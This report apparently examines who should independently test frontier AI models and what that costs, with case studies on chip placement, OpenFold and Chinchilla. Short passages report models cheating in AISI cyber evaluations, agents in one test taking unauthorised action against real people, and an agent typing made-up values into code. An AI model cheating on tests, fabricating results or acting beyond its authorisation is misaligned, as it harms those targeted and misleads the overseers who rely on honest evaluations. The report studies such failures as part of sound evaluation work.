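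A 2025 Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the government do the testing itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require the most powerful models to be tested at the Department of Energy before companies could sell them. The department already runs some of the country's largest supercomputers, so the plan would give one agency both the compute and the legal authority for testing.

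### The case for universities

Specialists test what their funders or clients request or the law requires. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A verifier would have no duty to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili than in English. AISI's remit is wider and includes emotional dependence on AI, but the government can narrow it. Academics choose their own questions and can more easily study how a government uses AI.

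Academics can also publish more. AISI sensibly keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret, so outsiders can't repeat them. Its trends report is meant to show general patterns rather than compare particular models or developers, although its blog posts on individual models do name them. An academic who tests for political bias can name the company and release every question and answer. But one who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons would have to be as secretive as AISI, and would lose most of this advantage.

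Specialist evaluators also need universities to train their staff. AISI recruited some of its first leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. If students can't work with large models at university, evaluators will have to train them on the job or hire from the companies they are supposed to check.

Academics can also check evaluators' results, which can be wrong even when everyone is honest. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and has shown that limiting the tokens an agent may use can change its measured ability. AISI published these problems itself, but another evaluator might miss them or prefer not to disclose them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of METR's arrangement with Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

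AISI has made evaluations easier to repeat by giving away Inspect, its software for running them. Some academic scrutiny of evaluators needs hardly any compute. For example, the researchers at Oxford and Witwatersrand who studied the institutes' joint tests mostly needed documents.

Universities seem less suited to testing agents that can attack computer systems. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and says more work remains. If a government institute with its own engineering team can lose control of a test, a small university group probably shouldn't run the same test on a shared cluster.

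### Possible divisions of labour

Goyal and colleagues describe two possible systems, one with a few embedded evaluators who have deep access and one with many outside auditors who have less access but more independence. A government could support both. Specialists would examine closed models before release, and universities would examine open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones.

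The specialists would need salaries and secure facilities but little public compute, because most of their tests would run on the companies' machines. Universities would need a budget for API fees and shared servers with enough memory for the largest open-weight models, such as sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If each test takes eleven GPU-hours, as in the 1,000-question example for V4-Flash, a thousand tests would take 11,000 GPU-hours, about 0.4% of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Agent tests and retraining would take more.

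The work could also be divided by subject. Specialists would evaluate dangerous capabilities, and universities would study questions such as fairness, where Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and compute helped more than deeper access to the model. For closed models, academics would mainly need money for queries.

Alternatively, universities could work for the specialists. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, which might be a university group. The group could then use the developer's systems and would need few GPUs of its own. But it would have to follow the verifier's rules on confidentiality, which might prevent it from publishing its findings, and on conflicts of interest, which might exclude a department that takes AI companies' money.

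AISI also already funds outside researchers. It has offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on the safety of AI in society, and its Alignment Project chose a first group of 60 projects in February 2026. A similar fund could pay universities to repeat a sample of AISI's tests on open-weight models. The universities would need the same hardware AISI used, and AISI would have to share its test questions in confidence.

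None of these arrangements would lead anyone to check how much compute a company used to train a model. Specialists have more urgent safety questions to study, and academics get little credit for confirming someone else's figure, so a government that wanted this done would have to commission it. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would occupy a cluster like the Kempner Institute's for more than three months.

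## What an independent evaluation costs

At current prices, a university group can put 1,000 questions to a commercial model for about $100, while a careful comparison of several AI agents can cost more than $300,000. Both bills have the same parts:

*cost = (models × tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token) + (GPU-hours × hourly price) + grading + staff*

The terms in the first bracket are multiplied together, so a group that doubles both the number of models and the number of repeats pays four times as much. Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, including any reasoning before the answer. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists the price of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the model writes 10,000 tokens on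 each of 1,000 short questions, the 10 million output tokens cost $100. The same amount of output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $40 at the peak price in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), and half that at other times.

Grading can cost far more than the answers. The earlier example, a study of medical advice in English and Kiswahili, needed 40,000 answers from a chatbot. At 2,000 tokens each, GPT-6 Sol would write them for about $800. A doctor who spent a minute grading each answer would need 667 hours and, at $100 an hour, would cost about $67,000. A sensible group would use an AI model to grade most of the answers and pay the doctor about $1,700 to check a sample of 1,000. A public programme could therefore replace the company's donated credits cheaply, but it would also have to pay for the doctor.

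### Where the published figures come from

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, collected the costs of many tests in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article argues that money now limits outside testers more than technical ability does. Its main figures come from three earlier papers and are mostly accurate, with some qualifications.

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, put 30 language models through a large set of written tests. The API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. The $85 paid for a code-writing model that answered only about a tenth as many queries as most of the others, and the cheapest evaluation of a general model cost $168. The API fees in HELM's table add up to about $43,000, and the ten open models took another 19,500 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total is about $92,000,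 close to the EvalEval article's estimate of $100,000. This total leaves out three closed models, whose owners covered the cost.

Cost limited even HELM's tests. When it tested whether models reproduce copyrighted text, it could afford only one answer per prompt, and it warned that this might be too few. It also left the commercial models out of some experiments on how prompt wording affects the score.

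Agents cost more to evaluate, because they may take dozens of steps on a single task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. An evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, which tests web browsing. On that benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on it, because they expected that to cost about $20,000. OpenAI donated credits for testing its own models.

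The EvalEval article also cites a total of $46,000, which it wrongly describes as an independent reproduction of HAL's figure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) took the costs from HAL's own records, including runs that the HAL team had added later, and Ndzomga was one of HAL's many co-authors. The two totals agree because they mostly count the same runs. For a small group, the paper's more useful number is the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks, which is about $800.

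The third figure, about $9,500 per agent, is for *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in API fees per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading each attempt with an AI judge cost $66, or $1,320 for all 20. Each attempt also used an A10, a modest data-centre GPU, for up to 12 hours. At the $1.50 an hour that the EvalEval article assumes, 240 GPU-hours add $360, for a total of $9,680. This pays for one attempt per paper, but the PaperBench team made three, which would cost about $29,000 per agent.

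Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single paper. Using o1 as the judge cost $830 per paper, and its grades matched the experts' only slightly better than those of a judge that cost $66. A version of the test that checks the code without running it costs about $4,200 per agent, but it can't show whether the code produces the right results.

None of these totals includes salaries. Suppose a specialist costs $150,000 a year with overheads, or about $3,000 a week. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their software, they say, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, so at that rate nine would have cost $27,000. For PaperBench, an expert spent several full days writing the grading scheme for each paper. At three days each, the 20 schemes would cost $36,000, almost four times as much as running one agent through the test. Other groups can reuse the software and the schemes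 without paying again, so a public programme might get more from paying people to build good tests than from paying many groups to run them.

### What eight repeats would cost

The EvalEval article recommends running each combination of agent and benchmark eight times, which would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000. In its example, an agent's score on a customer-service test fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. A company planning to let the agent deal with its customers would care more about the 25%. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every task in every run, it would have passed fewer than 2% of the tasks all eight times, so it evidently solved some tasks reliably and others by luck.

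Repeating everything eight times isn't always a good use of money, though. If a test has *n* tasks and the agent tries each one *k* times, the variance of its average score is roughly

*B/n + W/(n × k)*

where *B* measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks and *W* measures how erratic it is on the same task. Repeats reduce only the second term. Take a test of 50 tasks, drawn from a larger set that the tester really cares about. If the agent has an even chance on every task, the standard error is 7 percentage points with one attempt per task and 2.5 with eight. If it always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest, the standard error is 7 points however often the tester repeats them, and the money would be better spent on new tasks. A group could run two or three repeats on part of the test to find out which case it is in.

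### Hosting an open-weight model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory, plus some for the text it is processing. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so a group would need two servers of 80-gigabyte GPUs, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate in the EvalEval article, the sixteen GPUs cost $40 an hour, or $28,800 for a 30-day month. They could also hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

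That rate now looks low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts mid-October hourly prices for Nvidia's H100 at $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. *LongCapHarness* (2026) uses $3.85, from the cloud company Nebius, and *AIProver* (2026) uses Amazon's September list price of $6.88.

| Source of the price | Per H100-hour | Sixteen GPUs for 30 days |
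|---|---|---|
| *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* | $2.50 | $28,800 |
| EconoTimes, completed rentals | $2.74 | $31,600 |
| EconoTimes, advertised median | $3.53 | $40,700 |
| Nebius, in *LongCapHarness* | $3.85 | $44,400 |
| Amazon, in *AIProver* | $6.88 | $79,300 |

The completed-rental price had risen 4.6% in 30 days, and H100 prices rose again in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price difference between suppliers matters more than these changes. A group that pays Amazon's list price gets 40% as many hours for its money as one that pays the completed-rental price. This difference supports Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that governments negotiate a bulk price for academics.

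Few groups should rent the machines just to ask V4-Pro questions. At the completed-rental rate, a month of hosting costs as much as 8 billion output tokens from DeepSeek's API at peak prices. To break even, a group would have to generate about 3,000 tokens a second, day and night. Hosting makes sense when the test requires a private or unchanging copy, access to the model's internal activity, or retraining. A three-day rental would cost about $3,200.

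Idle time also belongs in the budget because a cloud company bills for the whole reservation, including any day the tester spends debugging. *AIProver* reserved two GPUs for three days for each system that ran an open-weight model locally, and counted the whole reservation as that system's GPU cost. The virtual-cell study counted only the time the GPUs were working.

On a public or university cluster, a researcher can repeat an evaluation many times without paying API fees. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ran 20 models on 120 questions, 80 times each. The 192,000 attempts took 7,445 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20,000, or $1,000 per model, at the price of completed H100 rentals. The same work would take 78 days on the four GPUs a typical academic has, or 19 days on sixteen.

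Some tests require the agent to train models. *ResearchGym* (2026), a fairly cheap example, costs a little over $300 in API fees and about $360 in GPU time. MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours for one pass, and the EvalEval article puts its total cost at about $5,500.

### How a small token budget hides what a model can do

A tester who can't afford many tokens may also get the wrong answer. Most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens and count an unfinished task as a failure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how agents' scores changed when the institute raised that limit in stages.

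Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task, and some of those tasks needed 50 million. On public software-engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance by about 25%. An agent can use the extra tokens to continue one attempt and fix its mistakes, or to start again several times.

AISI also estimated time horizons for cyber tasks. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

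| Token limit per task | One recent model | Models at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours |

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. For example, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

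Any error caused by a small budget makes a model look less capable than it is, but the effect depends on the claim being tested. If a company says its model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, a tester with a small budget may wrongly confirm it. If the company says the model can do a day's programming, the same tester may wrongly conclude that the company is exaggerating. A success on a small budget still shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do so within that budget.

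Suppose a group tests one model on 78 cyber tasks, the number in one of AISI's analyses. A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task allows at most 195 million tokens, and a limit of 50 million per task allows 3.9 billion. Most of these would be cached input tokens, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and companies charge less for text they have already processed. GPT-6 Sol's cached price is $0.20 per million tokens. If the tokens averaged $1 per million, the maximum bill would be $195 under the low limit and $3,900 under the high one. With ten attempts per task, the bill under the high limit could reach $39,000. The real bill would be lower, because an agent stops when it solves a task.

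Not every test needs this much. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets poor feedback. The study of medical advice could stay cheap, but a university that wants to measure hacking ability probably needs a grant. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, which would help small groups most.

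### Ways to make tests cheaper

Researchers can make written tests much shorter if they only want to rank models. The EvalEval article describes work on HELM that cut the computation by 100 to 200 times and left the ranking almost unchanged. In another case, 100 well-chosen questions replaced the 14,000 in a general-knowledge test, with an error of about 2%. Many questions add little because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. With a 100-fold cut, evaluating the most expensive model on HELM would have cost $109 instead of $10,926.

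A short test is much less useful for checking a safety claim. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 refusals in a row. Researchers also choose the questions for a short test using results from older models, and a new kind of model might do badly on the questions they dropped.

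Agent tests are harder to shorten. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which reduced the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the rankings. A single run of HAL would then cost $11,000 to $20,000, and eight runs would cost $91,000 to $160,000. The EvalEval article reports no general way to shorten tests that involve training models.

Groups could also share results, since many pay to run the same tests on the same models. The EvalEval Coalition has a standard format for publishing each answer and its score, and Kapoor and colleagues released all their agents' logs. Another group could spend its money on new questions, or look through the logs for errors. But it would have to trust that the first group ran the test properly. If the logs came from the model's developer, the check would no longer be independent. Published questions can also end up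 in the training data of later models.

Falling prices help too, but mostly with older models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores and prices of models from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate that the price of achieving the same benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and wrote more reasoning. The results for software engineering are the least certain because they are based on only 21 data points.

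HELM's most expensive evaluation used about 327 million tokens and cost $10,926. At GPT-6 Sol's input price, that many tokens would now cost about $650. But if the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the 591,000 queries, that would add about $5,900 and cancel more than half of the saving.

A university that waits a year can therefore repeat a $40,000 test for perhaps $4,000 to $8,000, if prices keep falling at the same rate. It would learn what people could do with last year's best model, which is useful when millions still use that model, but it would learn this too late to influence the release. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

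The model's tokens can be a small part of an evaluation's total cost, as AISI's latest network test shows. In the test, called Zero Energy, AISI (2026) had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were 12 runs and that the fastest cost about $50. At the median cost, all 12 would total about $2,000.

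Faisal also reports that experts spent five months building the network. If just two had worked on it full time, their salaries would have totaled about $125,000 under the earlier assumption, roughly 60 times the cost of the runs. AISI had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. A university that spent $2,000 on the public version would have tested the safeguards as well as the model, and might have lost its account. Older models were no substitute, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

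### How far queries and compute can replace access

Goyal and colleagues used their probes, small networks that act as auditors, to measure how far extra queries or compute can make up for poor access to a model. They trained probes with every combination of access, queries and probe size, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. A sloping curve means the tester can trade one resource for another, but if the curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't help.

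The effects in the table are changes in the probes' performance, measured by average error for the estimate of unfairness and by AUROC for the other tasks. A larger reduction in error is better. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
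|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with the larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect swapped answers | AUROC rises by 0.08 with the raw score, then by 0.06 and 0.05 with the most useful internal layers | Little gain beyond about 100 | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies by a language model | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

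For swapped answers, a probe that used only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. For lies, probes without access to the model's internal activity reached 0.90 with 3,000 examples, while probes with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000.

Goyal and colleagues don't convert these trade-offs into dollars, but at 500 output tokens each, the extra 2,900 examples would cost roughly $15 in queries to GPT-6 Sol. A tester would pay far more for access to the internal layer, but companies don't sell it. With an open-weight model of 72 billion parameters, the largest in the study, the tester could get that access by renting two GPUs for about $5.50 an hour.

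These numbers are probably optimistic for a real audit. Each point on the curves is the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which run would do best. For probes with full access and the most data, the average AUROC also fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. A university that bought access or queries expecting 0.99 could get much worse results.

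### What a university can pay for

The table orders these checks by cost. It leaves out staff costs and assumes that the tests already exist. GPU costs use the completed-rental price of $2.74.

| Check | Approximate cost | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions to GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | $100 | Department or project budget |
| One agent on eight HAL benchmarks, once | $800 | Department or project budget |
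| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on rented GPUs for three days | $3,200 | Project budget or small public allocation |
| One agent on PaperBench, once | $9,700 | Grant or public allocation |
| 78 cyber tasks, ten attempts each, high token limit | Up to $39,000 | Grant |
| All of HAL, eight times | $320,000 | Large grant or shared project |
| A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | $7.6 million | Special government commission |
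| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | $190 million | Probably none |

Most universities could pay for the cheapest tests themselves, including many studies of bias, refusals and factual accuracy. But even these costs are a problem for the many academics who have no budget for renting machines, so small, quick grants would help. The grants should cover API fees as well as GPU-hours.

Subsidies matter most for the evaluations in the middle of the table. Eight repeats of HAL would cost more than £200,000, the maximum AISI grant for research on AI in society, and the results would start to go out of date when the next model came out. It would make more sense for several universities to share the work and publish their logs than for each to apply alone. A public cluster could cover much of the cost of evaluating open-weight models, especially if it kept the largest ones loaded so that each group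 didn't have to rent and set up its own sixteen GPUs.

The bottom row shows the smallest training run that the FRONTIER Act would cover, 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the run would take about 69 million GPU-hours, or almost seven years on all 1,144 GPUs of Harvard's Kempner cluster. Renting the GPUs would cost $190 million, about 7% of the $2.6 billion once planned for all of NAIRR. That would cover one check of one model, with no allowance for failed runs. A government that doubted a company's figure for training compute could instead send two auditors to examine the company's records for six months. Their salaries would come to about $150,000, but the company would have to give them access.

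## How well outsiders have tested company claims, with and without large compute

The 2020 argument for public compute was based on the assumptions that some company claims take a lot of compute to check and that academics would check them if they had enough. Past cases partly support these assumptions. In a long dispute over how Google designs chips, the company rejected an academic test partly because the testers had used too little compute. But other outsiders have found serious mistakes using almost no compute.

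### Google's chip-placement method

Chip designers have to decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memories. A poor layout can make the chip slower or increase its power use. In a June 2021 paper in the journal *Nature*, Google researchers described an AI method that produced layouts in under six hours. They wrote that these matched or beat human experts' layouts on every key measure. They also reported better results than simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse.

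Google's method uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The software places the blocks one at a time and then gets a score based on wire length, how tightly the parts are packed, and how congested the wiring is. In a first stage called pre-training, Google trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its own AI chips so that the software could apply that experience to new designs.

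Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method on other chips. Google had published code in January 2022 but not all of its data. It supplied two parts of the code only as a program that others could run but not read, so the team had to work out what those parts did. They concluded that simulated annealing and human experts generally produced better layouts than Google's method.

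Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who helped develop the method at Google, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the team had not run it as *Nature* described. Their main complaint was that the team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go. In Google's own experiment on one processor design, the software needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. They also objected that the team had used too little compute and older chip technology, and had stopped training too early on the four designs for which it had published training curves.

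The San Diego team then ran the test again. Their revised paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review at an engineering journal in December 2025.

| | Google's *Nature* paper | First academic test | Updated academic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released parameters, and the team's own pre-training |
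| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes generating practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | About 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

The team still used less hardware than Google had. They justified this by citing a paper in which Google researchers recommended eight GPUs and found that adding more processes sped up training without improving the result. To make up for the slower hardware, they trained for twice as many rounds as Google suggested. On the one public Google design, their runs scored better than the results Google had posted, which suggests they were using the method properly.

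The extra compute did not reverse the result. The team tested three processor designs in each of three chip technologies. Simulated annealing scored better than Google's pre-trained software in six of the nine combinations, although Google's software did better on one measure of timing in most of them. On the two larger designs, human experts beat Google's software on the final measures of chip quality in five of six comparisons.

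Simulated annealing was also much cheaper. For one design, Google's software took 64 hours on an eight-GPU server plus five other servers, while simulated annealing took 11 hours on a single server. At the Google Cloud prices the team quotes, Google's software cost about $2,100 to run and simulated annealing about $36.

Pre-training can matter, as Google claimed. When the team enlarged Google's public design fourfold, the software failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's released parameters. Simulated annealing still scored about 2% better on that design, with wires about 12% shorter. On smaller designs, pre-training didn't noticeably speed up the software.

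The training runs in the updated paper's two main tables add up to about 14,000 GPU-hours, not counting failed runs, most repeats and pre-training. Renting that much GPU time would have cost about $57,000. The San Diego Supercomputer Center provided the machines. The runs would have taken almost five months on the four GPUs a typical academic can use, so access to a shared cluster helped the academics answer a company's objection. The academics also needed the parameters, which Google did not release until August 2024, three years after it made the claim.

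The dispute isn't fully settled. Goldie and colleagues wrote their reply before the updated test, and outsiders can't repeat some of their evidence. They point out that Google has used the method's layouts in three generations of its AI chips. They also report a blind internal study in which the method beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties, but the tools' licences forbid public comparisons. A separate Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the company released the code. By their account, *Nature* investigated the critics' concerns and found in Google's favour, and in September 2024 it published an addendum upholding the work.

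Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of Google's chip-layout method by anyone outside the original group as of November 2025. No university can attempt an exact one, because Google has kept its 20 training blocks secret. The method could work better on Google's chips than on the designs available to academics. Two runs of the software on identical machines with identical settings could also end differently, with one learning normally and the other failing. The score that the method tries to improve poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Among 30 good layouts of one design, the score had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but less than 0.1 with either measure of timing.

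Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Kahng was also senior author of RePlAce, one of the older methods that Google said it had beaten, and academics with no money at stake in a company's claim may still have a reputation to defend. Another group at Google concluded in 2022 that simulated annealing was better, but a company committee declined to publish their work, saying that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions. One member of that group, Igor Markov, later published a critique of the *Nature* paper while working for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The San Diego team best answered doubts about their motives by publishing their code and data, and others have since reproduced their simulated annealing results.

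### Retraining AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind released the trained model but not the code and data needed to train another. Outsiders could therefore check its predictions against laboratory results, but they couldn't easily find out whether the published training method would produce an equally good model, or which parts of the method mattered.

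In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe writing the missing training code for AlphaFold 2 and retraining the model. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper on the data they assembled, compares the retrained model, OpenFold, with AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein structures from an international prediction contest. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. The 95% confidence intervals, each about ten points wide, overlap almost completely. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half the structures.

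This was good evidence that DeepMind's recipe worked, and the company had little to dispute. The training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days on the team's 44 A100 GPUs. It would have taken about 17 months on four GPUs. Even so, it used less than 2% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3.

The replication was not completely independent. In part of the training process, the model learns from predictions made by an earlier version of itself. Training that earlier version as well would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's released model to make the predictions. The result shows that outsiders could reproduce AlphaFold 2 with some help from the original, but not that they could have done it without that help. With more compute, the team could have trained the earlier version too and tested this.

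A partial training run can answer some questions. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy after roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. A small group with four GPUs could do that much training in 16 days and test how a change to the data or design affects early learning, but not whether it affects the last few points of accuracy.

The replication also helped other researchers test what AlphaFold 2 had learned. Some proteins can switch between two different shapes, and AlphaFold 2 had correctly predicted both for some of these. It might have worked out the second shape from general principles or memorised it during training. DeepMind had not released its training data, but the OpenFold team had published a list of the 132,000 protein chains it used. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* compared the shape-switching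 proteins with that list and found all of them on it. The comparison took hardly any compute, but it showed only that AlphaFold 2 had probably been trained on those structures, not that its predictions depended on them.

A stronger test required a model trained without the alternative shapes. Two other researchers, Bryant and Noé, had made one, called CFold, by retraining AlphaFold 2's network. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative shapes left out of its training, mostly those that differed only modestly from the main shape. It consistently failed on proteins that switch between very different folds.

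In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (2025), Schafer and Porter used CFold for such a test at the US National Library of Medicine. They concluded that some of AlphaFold 2's successes depended on its training data. They were checking other scientists' inferences about the model rather than a specific claim by DeepMind, but their work shows how one group's training run can let others test a company's model without paying for a new run.

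### Recovering data from the Chinchilla paper

In 2022 DeepMind published advice on how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between making a language model larger and training it on more text. Its researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

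They estimated the rule in three ways. The third was to fit this equation to the results:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*L* is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute raised to the power *β/(α + β)*. A power of 0.5 means parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

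Repeating DeepMind's 400 training runs would have taken a great deal of compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute, instead extracted results from a chart in DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had not published its raw data, but the chart had a coloured dot for each model. Each dot's position showed the model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss. The team converted the chart into a file that listed each dot's coordinates and colour, and recovered about 240 usable results.

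When they fitted the equation to these results, they got noticeably different constants. DeepMind's fit gave a power of about 0.454, while theirs gave 0.513, which is much closer to equal growth. For a model the size of Chinchilla, DeepMind's equation implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had actually used. A developer with Chinchilla's budget who trusted the original equation would have trained a model of about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion.

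DeepMind also reported a suspiciously narrow range for the power, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the main cause was their software averaging the errors across models instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the software stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding added to the error. The published paper gave *β* as 0.28, but the Epoch AI team found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments left in the paper's source file. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that difference changes the equation's data term by about 13%.

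Epoch AI's check corrected one of DeepMind's calculations but supported its overall advice, since the new fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive the original analysis was to various changes and also found that the advice held up. The Epoch AI team needed statistical skill, an unusually informative chart and very little compute. But they had to assume that the data points in the chart were accurate. If DeepMind had measured the losses incorrectly, only new training runs would have revealed it.

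### Reading what agents did

Companies usually present an AI agent's high score as evidence that the agent can do the work in the test. Even a correct score may not show this, because the agent may have found the answers online or the test may accept bad work. Kapoor and colleagues looked for these problems in the logs of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which record each step an agent took.

Nobody could have read all 2.5 billion tokens of logs, so the team used a language model to search 2,184 of the logs for particular kinds of behaviour. They then hand-checked samples of what it had flagged. Between 87% and 100% of those flags were correct, depending on the test. They did not measure how much the model had missed, so their counts may be too low.

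Outside evaluators found eight cases on a test of web research in which an agent came across the official answer in an online copy of the test or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases, the agent did not use the answer. Another test asks agents to reproduce published research by running the original code. One agent couldn't get the code to work and typed made-up values into it, and another guessed the results from what it already knew. Both were supposed to do the kind of replication that this report's human testers do, and a score based only on the final answer might have given them credit.

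Agents with the same score can also differ greatly in how serious their mistakes are. In a test that simulated airline customer service, one agent charged a customer $2,010 when the budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. Another refunded $200 instead of $100. A company deciding whether to use these agents would want to know about such mistakes, but the test counts each one as an ordinary failure.

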